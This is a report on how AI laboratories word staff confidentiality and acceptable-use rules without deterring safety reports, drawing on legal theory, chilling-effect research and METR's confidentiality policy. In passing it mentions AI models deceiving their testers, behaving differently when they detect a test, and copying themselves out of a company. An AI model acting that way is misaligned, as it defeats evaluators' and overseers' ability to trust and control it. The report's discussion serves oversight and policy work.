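# Staff conduct and acceptable-use rules at AI laboratories: making them enforceable without deterring safety reports

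## The rules that bind staff at an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Like most technology companies, they bind their staff with contracts and written policies. Some of these rules protect property, such as the trained models, the methods used to build them and customer data. Others govern how staff treat one another, who may speak for the company, and where employees should report suspected problems.

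The people who build and test a model usually learn of its dangers first, so the rules also affect whether a warning reaches somebody who can act on it. Reports about a dangerous model nearly always contain confidential material, because an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe will want to show test results, logs or a description of how the system works, and an ordinary confidentiality rule covers all of those. The rule has to stop staff from selling this material to a competitor without deterring them from reporting a danger.

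### The documents

A new employee signs an employment contract, or in the United States often just an offer letter. It sets the job, the pay and usually a grant of shares, and normally obliges the employee to follow company policies. The employee also signs a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to reveal the company's information or use it outside the job. This promise normally continues after the employee leaves. The same document often contains other promises. Google's public Code of Conduct refers to a "Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement", which also covers who owns what an employee invents. Some confidentiality agreements contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in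 October 2026, published such a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Staff are also bound by company policies, which they acknowledge, often by completing a training course, but do not negotiate. The broadest is the code of conduct, which covers conflicts of interest, harassment, bribery and confidentiality in general terms. Google expects all employees and board members to know and follow its code, which refers them to other documents for detail, including an employee handbook on an internal site, a security policy and guidelines that sort data into classes such as "Confidential" and "Need to Know". OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) similarly refers staff to a "Behavior Spec", employee handbooks and company policies for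 the conduct it expects, and refers suppliers to a separate code. An outsider can therefore read the general code without learning the exact rules employees must follow.

An acceptable-use policy and a security policy, which many companies combine, set out what staff may do with the company's systems, data, devices and internal models. OpenAI's examples of security misconduct include improper system access, bypassing access controls, setting up unauthorised channels of communication, mishandling restricted data, and "exfiltration" (moving internal information out of the company). Companies with such policies usually reserve the right to monitor how staff use their systems. Google tells staff that it may monitor and disclose communications on its equipment where it has a business need, such as investigating suspected misconduct. An employee who drafts a complaint on a work laptop should assume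 that the employer can read it.

In this report, "acceptable use" means the rules for staff, and an employee who breaks them may lose their job. The phrase can also mean the terms that limit what customers may do with a company's products, as it did when Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies. Customers may lose the service if they break those terms.

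Rules on outside communication set out who may speak for the company and what needs approval. Google's staff may not give the impression that they speak for the company unless it has authorised them, and they must check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement on its behalf. Under the company's code, they should also generally consult two further policies before "any external communication or disclosure", a phrase that could cover a conference talk, a reply to a journalist and an email to an academic friend.

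Unlike the other policies, a policy for raising concerns tells staff what they may do. It names the people who receive complaints, describes what happens next and promises protection from retaliation, which means treating someone badly for raising a concern or helping someone else raise one. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that in October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy.

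Finally, an employer may ask a departing employee to sign an exit agreement, typically in return for money or another benefit. The agreement may repeat the duty of confidentiality, settle legal claims and add a non-disparagement clause.

A court or an arbitrator can enforce a signed contract, even years after the employee has left. A policy is mostly an instruction from the employer, who can usually rewrite it without asking anybody and enforces it mainly through power over the employee's job. The two can overlap, because a contract may require the employee to obey the policies, and former employees have sometimes argued in court that a code of conduct is itself a contract.

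### What a breach can cost

A small breach usually leads to discipline, such as a warning, a loss of access or a poor review. Google warns that failure to follow its code can lead to dismissal. OpenAI has dismissed staff over their handling of information more than once. In 2024 it fired two researchers for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, though it was unclear at the time what the two had leaked.

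Employers in the United States can dismiss staff easily because most jobs there are "at will", meaning either side can end the employment at any time without giving notice or a reason. An employer still may not dismiss someone for a reason that a law or contract forbids, such as making a protected disclosure (a report that the law shields from punishment), but the employee has to show that this was the real reason. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, and Transformer points out that those who lose their jobs could also lose large future payouts.

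Those payouts explain why money matters so much in this industry. Laboratories pay staff partly in equity that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. A person who leaves early normally gives up whatever has not yet vested. At OpenAI, a leaver who refused to sign the company's former exit agreement, or later broke it, could lose even vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars" according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on Willison's blog. The Information notes that OpenAI has since dropped the policy.

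A company can also sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, or go to a private arbitrator if the contract provides for one. Meta went to arbitration after Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta relied on an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book, and that on stage in London she stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

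Contractors face most of these risks with less protection. A laboratory's "extended workforce" includes temporary staff, vendors' employees and independent contractors. Google expects these workers to follow its code and can end their engagement if they do not. But their legal employer is often a staffing agency or supplier, so a law that protects the laboratory's "employees" may not cover them, and the laboratory can end their assignment without dismissing anyone. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives special protections to California-based employees whose work includes assessing or managing risk, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. Transformer adds that the law lacks the broader definition of "employees" in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

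A company can voluntarily fill part of this gap. OpenAI counts its extended workforce among the "personnel" it promises not to punish for speaking up. But it asks these workers to go to their primary employer first if a concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency, and that employer may depend on OpenAI for business. European law is more protective, and OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix to its policy that the protections extend to contractors and subcontractors where the EU's whistleblower directive requires it.

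### Why laboratories need strict rules

The case for strict rules is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Training can cost enormous sums, but the weights are easy to copy, and a thief with enough computers can run the model without any of the safeguards its developer put around it. Insiders are an obvious danger because they already have access.

Under SB 53, Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and it faces a fine of up to one million dollars for each violation if it fails to follow that framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, requires a security goal that covers insider threats, including a model that copies itself out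 of the company. A signatory that loses its weights has five days to tell the European AI Office. A laboratory is therefore not free to relax its access rules, and may itself be breaking the law if it lets staff ignore them.

Designs need a different sort of protection, because an employee can reveal much of what makes a model good, such as a training method, in conversation without copying a file. Google tells its staff that premature leaks to the press or to competitors can hurt product launches and eliminate its competitive advantage. Written rules for staff also serve a legal purpose, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and such rules are among the usual steps.

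Customer data is the simplest case. People type medical questions, source code and business plans into these systems and have no say in which employees can read them. Google lets staff use personal information only as its policies and data protection law authorise, and OpenAI treats misuse of customer or user data as misconduct. A safety concern will rarely require anyone to publish a customer's conversations, so a strict rule here does little to hinder safety reports.

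### Why safety reports matter

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, argues that only insiders will be able to see many of the risks. One reason is that a laboratory may use a model internally for months before selling it. Transformer notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge in that period, when no customer or independent researcher has seen the model. Insiders are also the most likely source of news that a company has quietly stopped applying a voluntary safety standard.

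Current and former employees made this case in June 2024 in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and about half withheld their names. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories stood to benefit from the protections they sought, but the OpenAI exit agreement, revealed only weeks earlier, made their complaint hard to dismiss.

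Much whistleblower law assumes that the employee is reporting a breach of law, which fits AI badly. If a team found that a model was unusually good at changing people's political opinions, and the company decided to release it anyway, the release might not break any law. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that even a law built around public health might not clearly cover risks from AI persuasion. OpenAI's policy allows for this by separating misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which need not involve wrongdoing and include insufficient safeguards and new risks from a model's growing capabilities. A safety concern in this wide sense is a belief that a laboratory's models, practices or decisions could cause harm, legal or not.

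### Four acts that people confuse

An employee with a worrying test result can argue about it at work, report it to a regulator, share it with an outside evaluator or give it to a journalist. Different rules apply to each of these, even though the document may be the same. In public debate, people tend to call all four whistleblowing or leaking, depending on their sympathies.

A ban on outside disclosure does not apply to internal dissent, whether it takes place in a research meeting, in a manager's office or through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI writes that it expects, values and protects such debate, and it invites staff to escalate a safety concern that ordinary discussion has not dealt with. But an employee who opens files outside their remit to build a case can still break the access rules in a security policy, even if they show the files only to their manager.

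A report to a regulator sends information outside the company, but to a public body with its own legal powers and duties. OpenAI tells its personnel that they are "always free" to go to an outside authority and need not warn the company, and it names the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California Attorney General among others. Google's code also mentions government agencies, but only for an employee who believes that "a violation of law has occurred", so that sentence does not cover concerns about lawful conduct.

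Sharing with an outside evaluator is the hardest of the four to classify. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation, such as the nonprofit METR, that assesses risk using the access a laboratory gives it to models, records or staff. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should bring in external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one, and give them adequate access. That may include access to the model's internal activations and to versions with most of the guardrails removed, which are among the most sensitive information a laboratory has. Some employees therefore pass secrets to outsiders as part of their job, and whether they have done so properly depends on what the company authorised, for whom and under what agreement. Google's general rule is to disclose to outside parties only what is needed, and only under a non-disclosure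 agreement.

An employee who misjudges the limits of that permission has little legal protection. California's protections cover reports to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information, one of them replied that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). More staff will soon be in his position, since OpenAI was by then finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to the statement in Financial Express'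 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

A leak to the press can make confidential information public, including to competitors, and the company cannot undo it. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, but acknowledges in its EU appendix that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has received a report and failed to act in time. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted companies to accept similar protection everywhere once other processes had failed. A non-disparagement clause can forbid public criticism even when it reveals no confidential information and so is not a leak.

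### Two tests for a rule

One way to judge a staff rule is to ask whether two managers, working separately, would reach the same verdict when everyone agrees on the facts, such as who sent which file to whom, and when. If they would not, the verdict will depend on who is judging, and perhaps on whether the employee is popular. The company will then struggle to defend its decision, and a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can easily use the rule to do so.

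The other test is whether someone who has a safety concern, but has not yet acted on it, can read the rule and be sure what they may do, what information they may use, and whom they may tell. They are probably reading alone, without a lawyer, and with a good deal of equity at stake. Someone in that position who is only fairly sure may well keep quiet.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other. "Never disclose company information to anyone outside the company" is easy to apply to a known act, and any two managers would agree on the result. But it appears to forbid reports to a regulator, which the law may well protect, and employees cannot tell from the text whether the company means to forbid them. "Handle information responsibly" fails both tests. A rule that passes both has to state which act it forbids and which reports it allows, which usually makes it longer than either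 of these examples.

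## Vague rules and specific rules

A policy might contain both "handle information responsibly" and "do not copy model weights to a device the company does not manage." These rules differ mainly in when somebody decides what they mean. The drafter of the rule about weights decided before any employee acted, but nobody decides what "responsibly" requires until a manager or an arbitrator looks at something an employee has already done.

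Lawyers call the sentence about weights a rule, or a bright-line rule, and the sentence about responsibility a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, also distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question. A one-line ban is a simple rule, and a ten-page table sorting every type of file into classes is a complex one. "Handle information responsibly" is a simple standard, and it becomes a complex one if the drafter adds that staff must weigh the sensitivity of the material, the audience, the purpose and the interests of the company. An employee who has weighed all four still doesn't know what is allowed, even though the longer version looks more precise.

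### The cost of writing and the cost of asking

Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because somebody has to think through the cases in advance. Standards usually take more work each time a person tries to figure out what they may do, and again when a decision-maker judges what that person did. So the choice between them depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

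To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory needs 200 hours to write a rule on what staff may tell outside evaluators, and each question under the rule takes one hour to answer. A standard on the same subject takes 20 hours to write, but each question takes five hours, because somebody has to gather the facts, consult a lawyer and argue about what "responsibly" means. After *n* questions, the rule has taken 200 + *n* hours and the standard 20 + 5*n*. Both total 245 hours after 45 questions, and the rule takes less total time from the next question onwards. By the 200th question, the rule has taken 400 hours and the standard 1,020.

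A company with a thousand staff would quickly get more than 45 questions about a subject like messaging apps, but it might never get that many about what to do when a foreign parliament summons an employee. If that question came up ten times, the standard would take 70 hours and the rule 210.

Employees try to answer some questions about a policy alone, such as whether they may send a message they are drafting. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to something they are about to do. A researcher who would need five hours and a lawyer to learn whether she may describe a test result will probably guess or keep the result to herself.

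Two features of companies make the burden of vague standards easy to underestimate. First, the legal department does most of the writing, but staff and their managers spend most of the time on questions about what the standards mean, so a company that watches only its legal budget will write too few specific rules. Second, companies usually keep disciplinary decisions private. Courts publish their judgments, so each decision under a legal standard makes the next case easier, but employees who wonder what "responsibly" means usually can't learn from earlier decisions.

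Bright-line rules prohibit some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. A ban on keeping company documents on personal phones applies to an employee who photographs the fire-escape plan, but not to one who memorises a training method and dictates it to a friend. The drafter can add exceptions and further bans, but employees may not read far enough into a long handbook to find them. In a later article, *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (1995) adds that more complex rules allow better control of behaviour but are harder to understand, so some people will choose not to learn them.

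### Vague, ambiguous and overbroad clauses

When staff complain that a clause is "vague", they may mean any of several faults, and each needs a different repair.

The clause "Do not share sensitive information with people who do not need it" is vague because "sensitive" and "need" have no clear limits. It plainly prohibits sending weights to a rival and plainly allows telling a colleague the lunch menu. But a researcher cannot tell from it whether she may inform an outside evaluator that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The drafter can reduce this vagueness with definitions and examples.

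"Staff may not share evaluations and safety reports that Legal has not approved" has a different fault, ambiguity. The sentence has two clear readings. Staff may share either kind of document once Legal approves it, or they may share approved safety reports but no evaluations at all. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes ambiguous statutes as having a finite number of possible meanings, often two. Once somebody notices the ambiguity, rewriting the sentence removes it. For criminal statutes, American courts also have the rule of lenity, under which they read such laws strictly, which favours the accused. A company policy has no such rule unless the company writes one, for example by promising not to discipline anyone who followed either of two reasonable readings.

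The rule "No employee may disclose any test result to anyone outside the company" is clear but overbroad. It would stop a researcher from giving a regulator evidence of a danger, or from showing an approved evaluator the results that the evaluator came to check. Defining its terms would not help, because everybody already understands it. The rule needs a specific exception, since adding "except where appropriate" would make it vague instead.

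Vagueness and overbreadth are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on a cautious reader. vLex's *Vagueness*, a legal reference article, explains that a vague law inhibits people because it is unclear, while an overbroad law inhibits them because it covers too much. It also notes that a vague law may work in practice like an overbroad one. An employee who cannot tell what a rule means by "sensitive" information may treat everything as sensitive, and the rule then stops her from sharing test results.

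### Fair notice

American courts strike down laws that are too vague, and they have developed a detailed constitutional account of what is wrong with vague rules. A standard reference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after the principal took no action on important complaints from Black students. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, who was fined $25 under each of two city ordinances. One ordinance barred anyone next to a school in session from wilfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its peace or good order. Grayned argued that this ordinance was unconstitutionally vague.

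The Court's first concern was fair notice. A vague law may trap innocent people because it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits and act accordingly. The Court was also concerned that a vague law leaves police officers, judges and juries to settle basic policy questions case by case on subjective grounds, with an obvious danger of discrimination. Finally, where a vague law touches on free speech, people who are unsure of the boundary say less than the law allows.

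Grayned still lost on the noise ordinance. The Court called the question close and wrote that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. It upheld the ordinance because the city could punish noise only if it was incompatible with normal school activity, the city showed that the noise caused the disruption, and the person acted wilfully. The Court contrasted this with a Cincinnati ordinance against people who gathered on the pavement and behaved in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", under which a violation depended entirely on who was annoyed.

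The phrase "noise or diversion" is about as vague as "sensitive information", but the Court accepted it because the ordinance tied it to a particular harm, a cause and a state of mind. A laboratory could write a confidentiality clause in the same way, punishing only an employee who knowingly reveals something that would help a competitor reproduce a model.

The second Rockford ordinance was far more specific. It banned picketing within 150 feet of a school, from half an hour before the school day until half an hour after it. The Court struck it down for treating people unequally, because it exempted peaceful picketing in labour disputes. A company could make the same mistake with a clear rule that let staff discuss published safety results with journalists only if they had nothing critical to add. A well-worded rule can also be enforced unfairly. Police officers testified that they had no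 way of picking out individuals during the arrests, and they apparently arrested only males. The Court did not rule on this, because Grayned had challenged only the text of the ordinances.

In the same year the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, because it gave ordinary people no fair notice, made crimes of normally innocent activities and left the police with almost unfettered discretion. Ogale (2022), writing in the Virginia Law Review, connects such cases to the separation of powers, on the grounds that a legislature that drafts a vague statute delegates lawmaking to other branches. Similarly, executives who approve a rule such as "handle information responsibly" leave whoever investigates the first complaint to decide what staff may tell an evaluator, probably in a hurry and with a particular employee in mind.

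The vagueness doctrine does not give a laboratory's staff a legal defence, because it rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which restrains governments but not private employers. A researcher dismissed by OpenAI or Anthropic cannot overturn the decision by showing that a court would have struck down the policy if it were a statute. Labour law does, however, limit how private employers may word some of their rules.

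Even government employees, whom the vagueness doctrine does cover, get limited protection from it. In *Christopher Keating v. University of South Dakota* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that a public university's "civility clause" was not void on its face, despite its broad language. For public employment, the court asked only whether ordinary people using common sense would realise that certain conduct put them at risk of dismissal. In an earlier case, the city of Amarillo, Texas, disciplined two police officers under general conduct regulations for private and otherwise lawful behaviour. The officers said they had no way of knowing the regulations covered it, but they lost in the lower courts, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court declined, over a dissent, to hear their case.

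### The case for leaving rules vague

A lawyer can give good reasons to prefer general wording. Any list of forbidden acts leaves loopholes, and a determined thief will look for them. Nobody can foresee the risks that next year's models will bring. Laboratories also employ highly trained professionals, who should be able to use their judgement. If these reasons are right, a broad duty of care protects a laboratory better than a list of bans.

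Specific rules leave loopholes when they list methods. A policy that forbids staff to send weights by email, memory stick or personal cloud account does not cover an employee who walks out with a hard drive. A bright-line rule can forbid a result instead: "Do not move model weights off approved systems by any means" leaves very few loopholes. Ideas are harder to protect this way than files. For ideas, a laboratory can add a general clause against deliberate evasion, provided that it has to show the evasion was deliberate, much as Rockford had to show wilfulness. How much a loophole matters also depends on the subject. A laboratory cannot get stolen weights back, so it should tolerate almost no gap in the rules that protect them. A gap in the rules on talking to a vetted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement does much less harm, and wording broad enough to close it will also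 stop conversations that the laboratory wants.

Drafters also cannot foresee everything. A policy written a few years ago would probably not have covered outside evaluators with desks in the building, an arrangement that The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports Anthropic has now agreed to. But a laboratory can change its policies far faster than a legislature can change the law. It can tell staff to stop a new practice today and discipline anyone who continues tomorrow. It gives up the power to punish people who did it before anyone objected, and fairness is a good reason to give that up. An employee who does something plainly terrible that no rule mentions will usually have broken a contract or the law anyway.

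Updating a rule takes time. In the earlier illustration, four revisions of 40 hours each would raise the total time spent writing and revising the rule to 360 hours and move the break-even point from 45 questions to 85. A standard may well be the better choice for a subject that changes every month and seldom comes up.

Under a standard, an investigator's judgement decides whether a safety researcher broke the rule. This weakens the argument from professional judgement, which is otherwise a stronger one because she knows better than a lawyer whether a chart gives away a training method. She has to decide beforehand, on what she knows at the time, while the investigator decides afterwards, knowing whether the information leaked and perhaps that she has been a nuisance. The dispute at OpenAI was partly about this difference. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their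 dismissals in open letter*, the company told The Wall Street Journal that the three researchers it dismissed had violated "clear policies", while they replied that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and wrote in their open letter that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI did not reveal the specifics, according to Khushi's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, so an outsider cannot tell whether the policies were clear.

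If a laboratory trusts its researchers' judgement, it can promise not to punish them for using that judgement in good faith, a promise that a vague duty does not include.

### Combining rules and standards

The simplest way to combine vague and specific rules is to state a general test and then give examples of what it permits and forbids. A laboratory might allow staff to tell an approved evaluator anything that would not help a competitor build the model. It could then specify that staff may share the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests, or a log in which it deceives its testers, but not the layout of the network or the mix of training data. These examples settle the cases they name and help readers judge others. The most useful examples are hard cases, such as a graph of how performance rose with extra training, because almost everyone already knows that selling the weights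 is forbidden.

The drafter also has to decide how a rule treats cases that no example covers. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which the company considers at high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal. Employees may discuss any subject not on the list of exceptions, so the company bears the risk of having forgotten something, whereas a ban with listed exceptions would put that risk on the employee.

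But the term "model architectures" is also vague. The dismissed OpenAI researchers had been worried about new architectures that could make systems harder to understand or control, so an exception of this kind may cover what a safety researcher most wants an evaluator to know. A pair of examples would settle whether it covers the bare statement that a planned design would leave humans unable to read the model's reasoning, or only the details of how the design works.

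A safe harbour is a promise not to punish certain conduct, whatever the general test might imply. American federal ethics rules contain a useful model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), employees who are unsure how the rules apply should ask an agency ethics official. If they disclose all the relevant circumstances and follow the advice in good faith, the agency will not discipline them for violating those rules. A related provision, the Code's *Civil, disciplinary, and other action*, makes a similar exception to civil action for people who relied on an official advisory opinion. Employees no longer have to guess how someone else will later interpret a rule, and the agency learns which of its rules confuse people.

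The Code of Federal Regulations' *Ethics advice* also describes limits to the federal model. An employee who follows the advice can still be prosecuted if the conduct was a crime, although prosecutors may take good-faith reliance into account. Conversations with the ethics official carry no attorney-client privilege, and the official must report any information about certain federal crimes. At a laboratory, the adviser would likewise work for the employer. An employee who wants to know whether she may take a document to a regulator may not want to reveal that she is considering it, so a laboratory should never require staff to seek internal advice before making a report that the law protects.

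For ordinary questions, an adviser is only useful if the answer arrives in time. A policy can name an adviser and a deputy and require a written answer, which the employee can keep, within, say, two working days. It should also state what happens if no answer arrives by then. If the employee asked to copy weights, the request should count as refused. If a researcher asked to send an approved evaluator a type of result that the policy already lists as permitted, the request should count as approved, because otherwise the adviser can block the exchange by not replying.

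### METR's confidentiality policy

METR has published excerpts and summaries, accurate as of 17 February 2026, of a policy that uses several of these devices. Its staff hold the secrets of companies whose unreleased models they test, and they also comment on those companies in public. The published material includes no figures on leaks before or after the policy, so it is evidence that an organisation can write and run rules like these, but not that the rules reduce leaks. A laboratory with far more staff might find the same system harder to maintain.

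The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted information concerns unreleased models, including their capabilities, the timing of evaluations and even which developer is involved. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know these details, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work.

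METR labels its Slack channels and documents with a prefix showing which level applies, and software blocks anyone from sharing a document externally unless somebody has explicitly marked it for that. The labels partly address Kaplow's worry about complex rules, because employees can read the label instead of learning the whole scheme. Somebody still has to choose the right label, and the published excerpts do not explain how staff settle disagreements about it.

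METR gives staff sample sentences for conversation, where no label is visible. Its general rule is that staff may not comment on laboratories on the basis of non-public information. They may say that a particular company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks. Unless they are making an official statement, they should avoid blanket claims, such as that no laboratory's model comes close to managing a particular task. Few people would infer this last restriction from an instruction to "be discreet". The excerpt does not give the reason for it, but it is probably that a listener who knows METR tests unreleased models may take such a remark as a hint about them.

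The policy also lists likely slips that people following a general standard would each have to discover alone. A calendar entry shown on the display outside a meeting room can reveal a project. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. A denial can too, because confirming that METR has no access to one model narrows down which models it might have access to.

New staff practise all this in one-to-one training, where a colleague asks them sensitive questions live, and the policy includes standard replies. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews them afterwards, and encourages staff to flag possible lapses in a dedicated channel. It says it actively recognises people who handle confidentiality carefully. The published description does not cover whether an entry in the log can count against the person who made the slip. A laboratory that copied the idea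 would have to decide this first, because employees who expect to be punished for a near-miss have a good reason not to report it.

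## How a rule can silence people it was not aimed at

A rule against leaks can stop a researcher from making a report that the rule allows. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In the standard account, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a rule chills an activity when fear of punishment deters people from taking part in it.

Most rules exist to deter somebody, so Schauer distinguished "benign deterrence" from the "invidious" chilling of activity that the Constitution protects. He was writing about governments and free speech, but the distinction also applies to employers. A confidentiality rule meant to stop an engineer from selling a training method has a chilling effect if it also stops her from telling a regulator about a failed safety test.

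An employee may keep quiet even if she believes the rules allow her to speak. Schauer argued that because the legal process makes mistakes, a rational person who "knows" her conduct is lawful still has to consider that a court might disagree. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which Jonathon Penney calls a classic example in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). An Alabama libel law required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. The Court thought some critics would hold back true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. A laboratory employee might likewise doubt that she could show, months later and without her work laptop, exactly what she told a regulator.

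### When silence is the rational choice

Schauer regarded the theory of chilling effects as a branch of decision theory, and a simple version of it fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance of punishment as the employee sees it, *C* the cost of that punishment to her, and *V* the value she places on making the report. She stays silent when

*p* × *C* > *V*

The numbers in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

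| Rule | Perceived chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected cost | Value of reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, allows the report | 2% | 100 | 2 | 10 | She reports |
| Vague | 15% | 100 | 15 | 10 | She stays silent |
| Clear, allows the report, harsher penalty | 2% | 600 | 12 | 10 | She stays silent |
| Clear, forbids the report | 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | She stays silent |

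In the first two rows, the punishment is dismissal. Under the clear rule, she puts her chance of losing her job at 2%, because a manager might misread the facts or act in bad faith. Under the vague rule, she puts it at 15%, because an honest manager might also decide that she failed to "handle information responsibly". With these values, she stops reporting once she thinks the chance is above 10%.

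A clearer rule has the opposite effect on someone who wants to break it. Suppose an engineer would gain 10 by passing a training method to a friend at a rival company. Under the vague rule, he might also see a 15% chance of punishment, which barely deters him. If the rule names training methods, he can't argue about what it meant, and he might put the chance at 40%. Clearer wording can therefore protect both secrets and safety reports, which a harsher penalty cannot do.

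In the third row, the laboratory keeps the clear rule but also makes an offender forfeit equity, which raises the cost to 600. The employee understands the rule and is almost sure she is following it, but the penalty is so heavy that even a small doubt keeps her quiet. She would report only if the perceived chance of the penalty fell below about 1.7%. A laboratory that wants severe penalties for stealing weights can attach them to that act and promise that an honest mistake about what a safety report may contain will lead to a warning at most. If the warning costs her 20, even the vague rule produces an expected cost of only 3.

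The fourth row is an overbroad rule, which forbids the report outright.

Employees also differ in how much they value reporting. Suppose twenty people could see the same worrying test result, and would value reporting it at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Under the clear rule, where the expected harm to the reporter is 2, nineteen of them would report it. Under the vague rule, where it is 15, only six would. If all twenty saw the result, the laboratory would hear about it under either rule. But if only two of them, chosen at random, saw it, the chance that neither would report it is 48% under the vague rule and zero under the clear one. This difference matters because a small team often knows something about a model that nobody else does.

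*V* is what the report is worth to the employee, which may be far less than it is worth to the public. It also depends on how likely she thinks it is that someone will act on the report. If she would value a report that led to action at 50 but sees only a one-in-five chance of that, *V* is 10. Doubling that chance would raise *V* to 20, and she would then report even under the vague rule.

### Penney's rival account

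Penney doubts that people often make this calculation. He cites psychological research in which people did not weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and often did not know the relevant law. He also cites reviews of criminal deterrence, one of which called its effects "modest to negligible". But much of that work concerns people who commit crimes, and a well-paid engineer with a week to decide whether to email a regulator is more likely to think about the consequences.

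Penney's evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about internet surveillance by the U.S. National Security Agency. Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "Al Qaeda", before and after the disclosures. His data covered 32 months and nearly 81 million page views. Average monthly views fell by 19.5% after the disclosures. When he allowed for existing trends and removed an outlier, he found a sudden drop of 693,617 views, about 25%, in June 2013. Traffic had been growing until then, but afterward it began to shrink. Articles about security and infrastructure, and the site's most popular articles, showed no similar drop.

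Penney concludes that fear of legal punishment cannot explain the change, because reading Wikipedia is legal and the press had reported no arrests for it. That seems a little too strong, since a reader might fear ending up on a watch list, and a tiny chance of something very unpleasant is enough to outweigh idle curiosity about dirty bombs. The study does show that people may avoid a lawful activity even when nobody has threatened to punish it.

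Penney thinks this happens because uncertain people copy others. He draws on an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room, where a stationary point of light appears to move, and asked them how far it had moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged on a shared figure when they answered aloud in groups of three. They kept to that figure when they later answered alone again.

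On this account, a new researcher who is unsure whether she may describe a test result to an outside evaluator notices that nobody else on her team does so, and follows their example without estimating any probabilities. Penney adds that chilling changes what people say as well as how often they speak. The researcher might still write a memo, but say that the model "shows some sensitivity to context" when she means that it behaves better if it detects a test. Penney also discusses the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they hold a minority view keep it to themselves, which makes the minority look even smaller. A safety team could stay silent for this reason even if all its members privately think a launch is premature.

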